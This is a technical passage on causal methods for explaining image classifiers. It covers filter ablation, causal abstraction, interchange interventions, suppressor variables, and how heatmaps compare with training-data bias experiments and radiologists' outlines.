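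Both results are correct. Zeroing filter 1 shows how much the score depends on the filter being active at all. Replacing its activation with the average shows how much the score depends on the filter being more active than usual, and here that makes no difference. A filter that responds to something in nearly every photograph can therefore be essential to the score without helping to explain what is special about this photograph.

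Zeroing also cannot show that a filter's inactivity mattered. Suppose a network classifies an animal as a horse partly because a filter for stripes detected nothing. That filter is already at zero, so CausAdv would label it non-causal. Setting it to its average activity instead might raise the score for "zebra" and change the answer. The Halpern-Pearl definitions can cover this case because they consider whether any other value of the variable, not only zero, would have changed the outcome. But without some limit on the values, almost any filter could qualify as a cause, since a large enough increase in its activity may outweigh all the other filters.

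Using the average also has a weakness, because the filter may never produce that value. For example, a filter that is at 0 on half of all photographs and at 10 on the other half has an average of 5. Copying the filter's feature map from another photograph guarantees a value that the filter can produce, but the effect then depends on the choice of photograph. A photograph of a zebra is the natural choice for finding out why the network answered "horse" and not "zebra".

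## Whether filters are the right variables for a causal model

Every removal experiment so far has assumed that filters are the right things to remove. Whoever builds a structural causal model has to choose its variables before writing any equations, and those variables could be pixels, cells, filters, whole layers or mixtures of filters.

Filters are an attractive choice because they are real parts of the network, and anyone with a copy of it can set a feature map to any value while leaving the other filters in that layer alone. Researchers can also read which filters affect which from the network's design and weights, whereas in medicine or economics, working out which variables affect which is most of the labour. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and change every small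 part of a network with perfect precision.

### A model with one number per filter

Narendra and colleagues built causal models of this kind for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Make each filter a variable, and draw an arrow to it from every filter in the layer before.
2. Reduce each feature map to one number, its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
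3. Run images through the network, zero a random 10% of the filters in a layer, and record the norms in the layers after it, so that the data include interventions.
4. For each filter, fit a linear regression that predicts its norm from the norms in the previous layer.
5. To predict the result of removing a filter, set its norm to zero and work forward through the regressions.

They chose regressions because a complete table of probabilities would be impossibly large. One filter in VGG19 can have 256 filters feeding into it, and even if each of those could only be on or off, the table would need 2²⁵⁶ rows, or about 10⁷⁷.

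To check the models, they classified the images with the regressions alone and compared the accuracy with the network's. The last two columns below, calculated for this report from the accuracies, give the smallest and largest share of images on which the causal model and the network could disagree, if both accuracies apply to the same images.

| Network | Accuracy of causal model | Accuracy of network | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
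|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.902 | 0.91 | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet32 | 0.727 | 0.924 | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| LeNet5 | 0.830 | 0.706 | 12.4% | 46.4% |

Narendra and colleagues call these results "reasonable and satisfactory". The VGG19 figure is striking for a chain of linear equations that represents each feature map by a single number. But accuracy measures agreement with the correct labels, and a model of a network should agree with the network, including its mistakes. The causal model could be as accurate as the network and still get different images wrong.

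LeNet5 is right 70.6% of the time, and a perfect model of it would be too, because it would repeat all of LeNet5's errors. Narendra and colleagues' model is right 83% of the time, so on at least 12.4% of the images it gives the correct answer where LeNet5 gives a wrong one. This is a defect in an explanation of LeNet5. Narendra and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Perhaps they fitted the final regressions to the correct labels instead of LeNet5's outputs, or measured the two accuracies on different images.

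The graph may be part of the problem for ResNet32. ResNets have shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the next few layers, and a graph with arrows only from each layer to the next omits them.

A more relevant check would be to zero the same filter in the network and in the causal model and compare the effects. Narendra and colleagues zeroed filters in the real networks to get their data, but they report no such comparison. They also rank VGG19's filters by how much the causal model's accuracy falls without each one. In the ninth convolutional layer, filters 309, 162 and 373 rank as the most important, but this is a finding about the regressions until someone zeroes those filters in VGG19 itself. They present their model as a less computationally demanding alternative to removing a filter and retraining the network, but measuring a filter's effect on the existing network requires only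 another run through the images.

There is also a problem with using the norm, which appears even in the two-filter network with class weights of 3 and −1. Keep filter 2 at its mean of 1, and give filter 1 either of these feature maps:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two activation maps for filter 1 can both have a norm of 4 but have means of 1 and 2, which give class scores of 2 and 5. Setting the filter's norm to 4 therefore doesn't determine a single class score.

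Narendra and colleagues lost even more information when they reduced each feature map to a single bit recording whether its norm was below a cutoff. With the best method of fitting the equations, those for VGG19 predicted these bits correctly 98.7% of the time on average, yet the causal models assembled from such equations classified images worse than random guessing. A causal model can therefore predict each variable well separately and still not behave like the network as a whole.

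In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) avoid the question of fit by experimenting on the network directly. They start at a class score and work backwards, one layer at a time. For each filter or neuron, they cut or weaken its outgoing connections, measure the change in the score over many images, and keep the unit if the score fell by a statistically significant amount. The units they keep become the targets for the layer before. This produces a graph of the units that a class depends on. When they varied how much they weakened the connections, 98% to 100% of the units appeared every time.

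This stability is partly due to arithmetic. For connections that lead straight to a class score, halving the weights halves the effect on every image, which cannot change the test result. With enough images, the test will also detect very small effects. But masking under 20% of the top-ranked units drastically reduced the accuracy of four ImageNet networks, so the graphs do identify units that matter. They do not show what the units respond to, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not aim for abstractions that people can interpret.

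### From the last layer to "macro causes"

Debbi gives a theoretical reason for restricting CausAdv to the filters of the last convolutional layer. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. CAM and Grad-CAM make their heatmaps from the last convolutional layer.
2. That layer holds high-level features, because it comes at the top of the network's causal hierarchy.
3. According to Beckers and Halpern, causal models have an abstraction structure in which "micro-level variables causally affect macro-level variables".
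4. Therefore the filters of the last convolutional layer are macro causes, and a causal analysis can concentrate on them.

The premise about CAM is true but does little to support the next one, because CAM has to use the last layer and Grad-CAM's designers chose it as a compromise. The premise about high-level features is true if "high-level" means in the late layers, but it may be false if "high-level" means that each filter matches a human concept, since many filters respond to several unrelated things.

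The appeal to abstraction fails for a different reason. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) ask when one causal model is a coarser description of another. One of their examples is an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33, such as older, wealthy voters, and has a variable for the number of votes from each group. A function, τ, turns any state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, here by adding up the votes in each group. A second function, ω, matches interventions in the detailed model with interventions in the coarse one. The coarse model is an abstraction only if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

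$$\tau(\text{result of } i \text{ in the detailed model}) = \text{result of } \omega(i) \text{ in the coarse model}.$$

Running an advertisement in the detailed model and then counting each group's votes must give the same totals as running it in the coarse model. Some interventions have no counterpart in the coarse model. For instance, forcing one voter to vote yes does not fix the group's total, because the total still depends on the other 32 votes.

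In this picture, the votes make up the group's total rather than cause it, and nobody can change the total while leaving every vote as it was. Filters in successive layers are causally related instead. An experimenter can overwrite a feature map in VGG-16's thirteenth convolutional layer while the twelfth stays exactly the same. The twelfth layer's filters cause the thirteenth's activity, and both layers belong to the same model at the same level of detail. The thirteenth layer comes later in the computation, but a description of it is not a coarser description of the whole network.

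Beckers and Halpern close by suggesting, as a topic for future work, that a low-level event in one model might cause a high-level event in another. This would relate events in two different models, so it does not make one layer of a network an abstraction of another.

On a more charitable reading, the argument is that a model containing only the image, the 512 filters of the last layer and the output is a legitimate simplification of the network. Geiger and colleagues show that one can build any abstraction of this kind from three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. This model uses the first operation, since it ignores the earlier layers. But ignoring all layers except the fifth would be equally legitimate, so the simplification doesn't make the last layer's filters any more "macro" than the fifth layer's.

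### When a filter really is a coarse variable

A filter can be a coarse variable relative to the numbers in its own feature map. In the two-filter network, the detailed model has eight numbers, four for each filter, and the class score. The coarse model has the two means, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the equation

$$S = 3a_1 - a_2.$$

All changes to the eight numbers that produce the same means also produce the same score, so interventions on the two levels match. Beckers and Halpern work through a similar example, in which averages replace long lists of variables. Their example requires every variable in the list to have the same total influence, and average pooling guarantees this by giving every position in a feature map the same weight.

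If the head weights positions unequally, the mean no longer determines the score. With the earlier weights, which count only the top row, a single 4 in the top-left corner gives a score of 4 and a single 4 in the bottom-right corner gives 0, although the mean is 1 in both cases. Equal weighting therefore makes it possible to replace a filter with a single number, just as it makes a heatmap cell's value an exact effect. In other networks, the variable has to be the whole feature map.

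Another of their examples shows why it is awkward to use both cells and filters as variables in one model. In a grid of 100×100 black or white pixels, the coarse variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so an intervention can't set the two counts independently. Cells and filters overlap in the same way. The number 4 at the top left of filter 1's map belongs both to filter 1 and to the top-left cell, so removing the filter also changes the cell. A cell and a filter can both be causes, but they are not separate causes whose effects can be added.

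### The same score in other variables

Even where a filter's mean is a legitimate variable, it is not the only one. Define two new variables as the sum and the difference of the two filters' means:

$$u = a_1 + a_2, \qquad v = a_1 - a_2.$$

The class score is then

$$S = 3a_1 - a_2 = u + 2v.$$

This is the same function of the same image, and $u$ and $v$ determine $a_1$ and $a_2$. On the usual image, $a_1$ is 2 and $a_2$ is 1, so $u$ is 3, $v$ is 1 and the score is 5. The table gives the effect of setting each variable to zero while holding its partner fixed.

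| Set to zero | Held fixed | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $a_2 = 1$ | −1 | −6 |
| $a_2$ | $a_1 = 2$ | 6 | +1 |
| $u$ | $v = 1$ | 2 | −3 |
| $v$ | $u = 3$ | 3 | −2 |

If the variables are the filters, one strongly raises the class score and the other lowers it. If they are $u$ and $v$, both raise the score and neither dominates. A third choice is the pair $s = 3a_1 - a_2$ and $t = a_1 + 3a_2$. Here $s$ is the score itself and $t$ has no effect on it, so the model has exactly one cause. The same construction works with 512 filters.

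These results are consistent with each other because each describes a different experiment. Setting $v$ to zero while holding $u$ at 3 gives both filters a mean of 1.5, which is very different from switching filter 1 off. Concluding from a ranking that one variable was *the* main cause of the answer is problematic, because that conclusion depends on which variables were listed as well as on the network.

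Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) make the same point in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They imagine adding two layers to a network, one that multiplies the activations by a matrix and one that multiplies the result by the matrix's inverse. The second layer undoes the first, so the output doesn't change, but the activations between them could be almost any mixture of the originals. They conclude that the particular numbers a network computes have no special relevance. Geiger and colleagues call a reversible change of variables a bijective translation and treat the models before and after it as equivalent descriptions of one causal system.

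### Does ReLU favour filters?

The best defense of filters as variables is that the network does not treat all mixtures of filters alike, because ReLU acts on each filter separately. Suppose that before ReLU, filter 1 has the value 2 at some position and filter 2 has the value −1. ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged and turns the −1 into 0. Changing filter 2's value before ReLU would not have changed ReLU's output for filter 1.

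The sum and difference lack this independence. Before ReLU they are 1 and 3, and afterwards both are 2. The new sum depends on both the old sum and the old difference. Each filter therefore has its own simple mechanism, while the mechanisms for $u$ and $v$ each involve both variables.

ReLU also gives zero a meaning. A filter is often at zero, which means it detected nothing, whereas $v = 0$ only means that two filters were equally active. Some interventions on mixtures would also put the layer in an impossible state. For example, setting $u$ to 0 with $v$ at 1 would require $a_2$ to be −0.5, but an average of ReLU outputs cannot be negative.

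These are good reasons to treat filters as the natural units for experiments, but weaker reasons to expect each filter to stand for one thing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the term "privileged bases hypothesis" for the view that individual neurons have a special role in encoding information, and they say that most evidence for it is indirect. There is some direct evidence for convolutional networks, since AlexNet's filters matched far more concepts than random mixtures of them did. But combinations of filters chosen for each concept usually matched it at least as well as the best single filter did.

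A claim about what causes the class score concerns what the head does with the last convolutional layer's values after ReLU. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the head computes a weighted sum of those values, which can be written just as simply using any set of mixtures of the filters. In such a network, ReLU is a reason to use filters when describing how the convolutional layer gets its values, but not when describing what causes the class score.

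### Learned concepts as variables

Harradon and colleagues say that a causal model with every neuron as a variable would be technically correct but would be a poor explanation. Someone who wants to know why a network detected a pedestrian may ask whether the head mattered, and they cannot use a model whose only variables are neurons to find out.

They therefore learn new variables. At three or four depths in a network, they insert an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the activity into a set of simpler maps and rebuilds the activity from them. They train it to rebuild the activity approximately, leave the network's final output almost unchanged, and produce sparse, smooth maps, qualities they take as a sign that people will find the maps interpretable. They then set each map to zero with probability 0.1, reduce every map to its average, sort the averages into two bins, and fit a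 causal model to the results.

In a VGG16 that detects pedestrians, the map with the largest average effect on the output had an effect of 0.175. The average effect was 0.097 for a map that seemed to follow a person's outline and 0.0007 for one that seemed to pick out feet. Harradon and colleagues suggest that whether feet are visible may have little influence on the classification.

This is much closer to the kind of answer people want. It is still open to the doubts about naming filters, because "outline" and "feet" are the researchers' descriptions of pictures that activate the maps in similar ways. The low score for feet shows that one map has little effect, but the network could still rely on feet if other maps also carry information about them. The two bins are also a concern, given what happened when Narendra and colleagues reduced each filter to one bit. The paper does not compare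 the fitted model's predictions with the effects of new interventions.

They expect zeroing a learned map to keep the reconstructed activity realistic, whereas overwriting activations directly may produce states that no image could cause. This is plausible because the autoencoder has learned which activations occur together. However, zeroing a map may also give the decoder an input unlike any in its training data.

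### Swapping instead of removing

Geiger and colleagues start with a hypothesis about how the network solves its task, rather than extracting variables and then interpreting them. They write the hypothesis as a small causal model and test whether that model is an abstraction of the network. The test uses interchange interventions, which copy activity from one run of the network into another.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a network answers "zebra" when two things are true of a picture, that it contains something horse-shaped and that it contains stripes. Suppose also that a certain group of filters is supposed to carry the information about stripes. The test would then go like this:

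1. Run the network on a base image, say a brown horse.
2. Run it on a source image, say a striped sofa, and save the feature maps of the "stripes" filters.
3. Run the horse again with the saved maps in place of its own.
4. Make the same swap in the small model, which now has a horse shape and stripes and so predicts "zebra".
5. Check whether the network also answers "zebra".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of images, in which the network and the small model produce the same output. Unlike Narendra and colleagues' check, it compares the small model with the network, and does so under interventions.

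Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a puzzle. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their small model computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They built a network by hand to use the same method, with four neurons for each pair. Each test ran the network on one input, with one pair's neurons set to their values from a second input and the other pair's set to their values from a third. With 81 possible inputs, there were 81³, or 531,441, cases, and the network and the small model gave the same answer in all of them. When they trained a network on the puzzle, inspecting its weights did not reveal whether it used the same method. A search over rotations of its hidden layer, called distributed alignment search, found mixtures of neurons that played the roles of the two pair comparisons.

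Swapping has two advantages over removal. The copied feature maps are ones that the filters really produce, though perhaps not in that combination. Swapping also tests a more specific claim. As Geiger and colleagues put it, removal studies try to determine whether a network uses a concept but do not characterise how. If copying the stripes filters' feature maps from an image of a sofa makes the network classify a horse as a zebra, far fewer explanations remain open than if zeroing those filters lowers a zebra's score.

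This approach requires someone to first propose a small model, and it's far from obvious what that model should be for a chest scan or a photograph of a nurse. The puzzle had an exact solution that fits in one sentence, but a classifier with a thousand classes may have no short description that matches it under all swaps.

### Choosing between units

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) survey the units that researchers have used in causal studies of networks, from single neurons to whole layers. They concentrate on language models but say most of the methods could apply to any network. In their account, good units use as little of the network as possible (sparsity), explain behaviour on a wide range of data (generality), explain the behaviour of interest and little else (selectivity), and stay true to the original network (faithfulness). If the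 goal is to explain the network to people, the units should also be understandable. Mueller and colleagues consider this the hardest criterion to measure.

The criteria conflict with each other. Treating the whole network as a single unit would account for everything it does, but wouldn't help anyone understand it. Filters do well on faithfulness because they are part of the network and need no separate model. They often do badly on selectivity. For example, a filter that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids affects the scores of unrelated classes. Their sparsity depends on the concept, since some concepts need only a few filters and others need over a hundred.

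The right unit also depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues give less weight to understandability when the aim is only to locate an ability in order to edit it. By that standard, filters suit Debbi's detector for adversarial images quite well, since it only compares profiles of removal effects, which doesn't require interpreting the filters. The same filters may be poor variables for explaining to a doctor why a network flagged a scan.

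### When several models pass the test

Recent results suggest that matching under interventions does not pick out one correct causal model, so researchers may not be able to settle the choice of variables by trying many and keeping the model that passes. Sutter and colleagues cite a finding by Méloux and colleagues that many different algorithms can align with the same network, and prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated.

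Language models with random weights could not work out which person in a sentence was the indirect object. Yet interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% when the translation between the network and the causal model was flexible enough. The score therefore reflected the translation's flexibility, not the network's ability to do the task. Limiting the translation to linear mixtures prevents this result from being proved in general, but researchers must then assume that the network stores its information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks store some of it in other ways.

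Even linear mixtures can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a spurious variable made from two unrelated directions in a layer. One direction distinguishes inputs by a property the network does not use for the task, and the other affects the output. An axis running diagonally between them appears to connect the property to the output.

The sum and difference from earlier are enough to build an example. Suppose one filter detects fur and has mean $a$, another detects grass and has mean $g$, and the score for "cat" is $3a$, so grass does not affect it. Two photographs have the same amount of fur, but only the second has grass.

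| | $a$ (fur) | $g$ (grass) | $a + g$ | $a - g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base photograph | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Source photograph | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Base with $a + g$ copied from source | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Copying the sum from the source while keeping the base's difference raises the cat score from 6 to 9. The photographs differ only in their grass, but the swap changes the fur filter, which a difference in grass never does in the network itself. The increase therefore doesn't show that grass raises the network's cat score.

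Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search with a restricted class of linear mixtures to find such variables in trained language models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a variable must match the hypothesised model under interventions to be faithful, but that matching is not sufficient.

Swapping only whole filters prevents this illusion. Copying the grass filter, the fur filter or both leaves the score at 6. Because the filters are fixed before the experiment begins, no search can blend an irrelevant one with an influential one to produce the expected result. However, this restriction may miss a concept that the network spreads over several filters. A researcher who finds an effect with a mixture can repeat the swap with its component filters. If the effect disappears, as it does here, the researcher needs further evidence before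 treating the mixture as something the network uses.

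## From causes of the output to causes in the world

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia, and a deletion experiment confirms that a white patch in the left lung raised the score. There are still three different things a doctor might want to know:

1. What in this image, or in the network, caused this score?
2. Why did training produce a network that responds to such patches?
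3. What caused the patient's pneumonia?

The experiment shows only what caused the score. Painting over the white patch would lower the score without making the patient any less ill, because the pneumonia caused the patch. The pneumonia itself probably came from an infection. The network responds to white patches because of the scans and labels in its training data, which nobody can determine from a single X-ray.

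*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes three causal arrangements that a classifier can exploit equally well. A feature may cause the condition, as when a genetic mutation makes a disease more likely. The condition may cause the feature, as with the white patch. Or something else may cause both, as when a photographer who mostly photographs dogs puts a watermark on every picture. In each case the feature is correlated with the label, and training rewards the network for using it. Networks trained under the three arrangements could therefore compute exactly the same function of their inputs, and no experiment on the networks alone would reveal which arrangement holds in the world.

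### A cause of the score that is unrelated to the disease

A feature can even cause the output without being associated with the label, in which case it is called a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. One input is signal plus noise, the other is the same noise alone, and the classifier subtracts the second from the first to recover the signal.

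In an X-ray, the first input could be the brightness of some lung tissue, which depends on both the disease and the film's exposure. The second could be the brightness of a blank strip at the edge, which depends only on the exposure. Suppose the disease adds 2 to the tissue's brightness, and the exposure is 1 or 3, equally often for ill and healthy patients.

| Patient | Exposure | Tissue | Strip | Score (tissue − strip) | Score with strip set to 0 |
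|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ill | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ill | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The score separates the ill from the healthy perfectly. The strip alone cannot distinguish the two groups, since it is 1 or 3 equally often in both. But setting it to zero changes every patient's score, so it is a cause of the score by the interventionist definition.

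The strip helps because the tissue's brightness has two causes. Among X-rays with a tissue brightness of 3, the patient with the dark strip is ill and the one with the bright strip is healthy. A variable with two causes is called a collider, and looking only at cases with a given value of it can create an association between otherwise unrelated causes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and this collider bias as "two sides of the same coin".

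*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If a technician increases the exposure, the tissue and the strip brighten equally and the score stays the same, but editing only the strip changes the score. So the strip's value affects the score, but the exposure that produced this value has no overall effect.

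Would the strip show up in a heatmap? With plain subtraction its value is negative, so Grad-CAM's cut at zero would hide it. But a network could just as well learn a filter for how dark the strip is. If darkness is 4 minus the exposure, the same score is

$$S = \text{tissue} + \text{darkness} - 4.$$

For the ill patient with an exposure of 1, tissue and darkness are both 3. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one cell for tissue and one for darkness, followed by average pooling and one linear layer. The heatmap is equally red over the lung and the blank strip, and both values are exact, because deleting either cell lowers the score by 3, from 2 to −1. If the network diagnoses pneumonia at scores above 1, either deletion reverses the diagnosis. Half of the heat therefore lies on a part of the film unrelated to the disease, even though the heatmap is perfectly faithful to the network.

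Wilming and colleagues also work out a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. The best possible classifier then gives the inputs weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two noises and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. If $c\,s_1$ is greater than $s_2$, the uninformative input gets the larger weight. For a linear model the weights are the gradients, so a ranking by size of gradient would put the uninformative input first. Removal tests don't correct this. Deleting the suppressor really does make the classifier worse, so a method that highlights it appears faithful. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods perform poorly when suppressors are present.

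Whether the maps perform "poorly" depends on how importance is defined, however. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so by their standard heat on the strip is a mistake. But the heat correctly shows what caused the score, and an engineer who plans to crop the edges of the films would want to know about it. The same map would mislead a radiologist looking for signs of disease.

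One alternative, called Pattern, measures how each input varies with the model's output across many cases. It gives the strip zero because the score in the example varies with the disease and not with the exposure. But it would still highlight a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of dogs, because the watermark is correlated with the label. Pattern avoids highlighting suppressors, but it still identifies only associations, and determining which of them are causes in the world requires other evidence.

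Suppressors are probably common. Haufe and colleagues give the example of blood pressure, which rises with age. A model that predicts a disease from blood pressure may need the patient's age to correct for this, even if the disease is equally common at all ages. Lighting and weather could play the same role in photographs.

### Changing the training data

Researchers can investigate why a network responds as it does by changing its training data. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with a network that classified people as doctors or nurses. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that it had learned a gender stereotype. The original training images were the top 250 search results for each occupation, and 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained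 the network. Its accuracy on a gender-balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. In the examples they show, the heatmaps now highlighted short sleeves, white coats and stethoscopes instead.

The heatmaps led to a hypothesis, which was then tested by training on a new set of images. Changing the training set was an intervention on a cause of the network itself, and no deletion in the finished network could substitute for it. The number of images stayed the same, so the improvement can't simply be due to more data.

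A network that used only gender would correctly classify 85.5% of photographs like the search results (the average of 78% and 93%), but only half of a balanced test set. The original network correctly classified 82% of the balanced set, so it must have relied heavily on something besides gender.

Several other explanations remain. The added photographs may have differed from the ones they replaced in more than gender, for instance by showing uniforms more clearly or a wider range of settings. The experiment also can't separate the effect of hair from that of faces, make-up or anything else that differs between men and women in such pictures. It compares only two networks, and even networks trained on the same images can differ somewhat by chance. A useful control would replace the same number of photographs without changing the proportion of men and women. It would also help to train each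 network several times.

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, ran a more controlled experiment. They collected equal numbers of images of male and female doctors and nurses, balanced for skin colour, and trained five AlexNets with different proportions of men and women in each occupation. They then inspected 200 Grad-CAM maps per network and counted those that highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one gender. The accuracies below are averages of the figures they give for each group.

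| Men among doctors, women among nurses | Accuracy on male doctors and female nurses | Accuracy on female doctors and male nurses | Maps on face or hair, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.3% | 59.9% | 38 |
| 75% | 78.5% | 74.8% | 40 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 79.8% | 32 |
| 25% | 71.8% | 81.0% | 36 |
| 0% | 60.1% | 86.0% | 38 |

The accuracies are good evidence that the training data caused the bias, because the advantage reverses when the proportions do. The heatmaps hardly change with the proportions. Even the network with balanced training data had 32 maps on the face or hair, compared with 38 for the two most biased networks. Someone with only one network could not have estimated its bias from the maps.

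The maps were more informative when combined with the network's mistakes. The network trained only on male doctors and female nurses misclassified 19 of the 38 pictures with heat on the face or hair, compared with 7 of 32 for the balanced network. So Selvaraju and colleagues' hunch was reasonable, especially since they had also noticed the network misclassifying female doctors and male nurses, but heat on a face was weak evidence for that hunch.

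Clark and colleagues found a similar problem with other attribution methods. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three conditions, with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the watermark no longer went with the class. But in all three conditions, whenever a test picture had a watermark, the attribution maps gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the relative importance of that area.

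They conclude that the maps mostly followed how conspicuous the watermark was. This may be partly because some of these methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, which makes bright pixels count for more. When the researchers reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, two of the five methods gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it, and a third method did so for networks that had seen watermarks in training.

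Grad-CAM was not among the five, and it multiplies gradients by activations in the last layer, not by pixel values. In Birchfield's experiment with white squares, Grad-CAM's peak never fell on the square when the network had trained without squares. This is a better result, but Birchfield did not test the most relevant comparison here, a network for which the squares were common but uninformative.

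### Equally good predictions from different evidence

Sometimes a network predicts a human judgment, and researchers hope the heatmap will reveal what people base that judgment on. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested this with 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They kept the convolutional layers of six pretrained networks unchanged and trained a small new head on each network to predict the average rating.

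The two best networks, DenseNet161 and a ResNet pretrained without labels using the Barlow Twins method, reached correlations of 0.63 and 0.62 with the human ratings. The highest achievable correlation was about 0.82 because the ratings were noisy.

Retraining a network's head ten times with different random starts gave similar Grad-CAM maps, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some of this similarity comes from keeping the convolutional layers fixed. Maps from different networks agreed only weakly to moderately, even where the networks' predictions were about equally good.

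Errors in Grad-CAM could produce some of this disagreement. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because when Re Depaolini and Hasson masked small patches of each image and measured the change in the predicted rating, the resulting maps agreed even less. The average correlations were near zero, except for a correlation of 0.35 between the maps of the two VGG networks. But maps made pixel by pixel are noisier than Grad-CAM's smooth maps, which would also lower the correlations.

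The VGG networks show how a heatmap can be correct about a network's output but misleading about authenticity. Their predictions correlated with rated authenticity at 0.54 and 0.56. But people tended to rate sharp, well-made images as authentic, and rated quality correlated with rated authenticity at 0.84. After a statistical adjustment for quality, the VGG correlations dropped to 0.01 and 0.03. A perfect map of what raised a VGG network's output would therefore mostly show where the network detected signs of quality.

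"Non-identifiability" means that the available data fit more than one explanation. If two networks predict people's ratings equally well from different parts of an image, at least one of their heatmaps is an incomplete or wrong account of what people relied on, and prediction accuracy can't be used to tell which. Each map might show part of what people relied on, or all of them might be wrong, because an impression such as odd lighting need not come from any one place. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that heatmaps from such networks are weak evidence about how people judge images. Comparing several networks is a sensible precaution, but even if their heatmaps agreed completely, people might rely on different evidence. Finding out would require changing the highlighted parts and asking people to rate the images again.

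### Agreement with radiologists

In medicine, the usual check is to compare heatmaps with what experts mark on the same scans. For example, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. It also measured how well other radiologists matched those outlines, which gives a realistic upper standard, since experts don't draw identical outlines. Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

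Comparing a heatmap with radiologists' outlines is useful for anyone who wants the heatmap to locate an abnormality. The comparison measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what people expect. Faithfulness is how well it fits what the network computed, and a map can have either property without the other. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors have inserted to treat it, a faithful map highlights the tube and scores badly against the outlines, while an unfaithful map that happens to cover the lung scores well and hides the network's reliance on the tube.

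Low agreement is therefore hard to interpret. The network may have used something else, the method may have misrepresented the network, or the heatmap's grid may have been too coarse for a small lesion. The large gap for small and complex abnormalities fits the last explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the network was more confident. The network may have been confident because it had found the abnormality, or conspicuous abnormalities may be easier both to classify and to highlight.

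People's trust in heatmaps is no better a test. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers pairs of explanations, one from AlexNet and one from the more accurate VGG-16, for images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable by 1.27 points when they saw Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 when they saw Guided Backpropagation. The workers correctly favored the better network, but Guided Backpropagation's pictures hardly depend on a network's learned weights, so the workers may have been responding largely to how the pictures looked.

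Haufe and colleagues add that experts may accept a wrong explanation because it fits their beliefs, or reject a correct one because the network has found a real pattern that medicine doesn't yet know about. If experts then revise their beliefs to fit a misleading heatmap, later comparisons with their judgment will make the heatmap look better than it is.

Researchers could test whether the network relied on a lesion, regardless of the heatmap, by replacing the lesion in the image with healthy-looking tissue and making a similar edit elsewhere in the lung as a control. This test would not show what made the patient ill. For that, researchers need evidence about patients, such as a trial in which some of them receive a treatment that removes the suspected cause.
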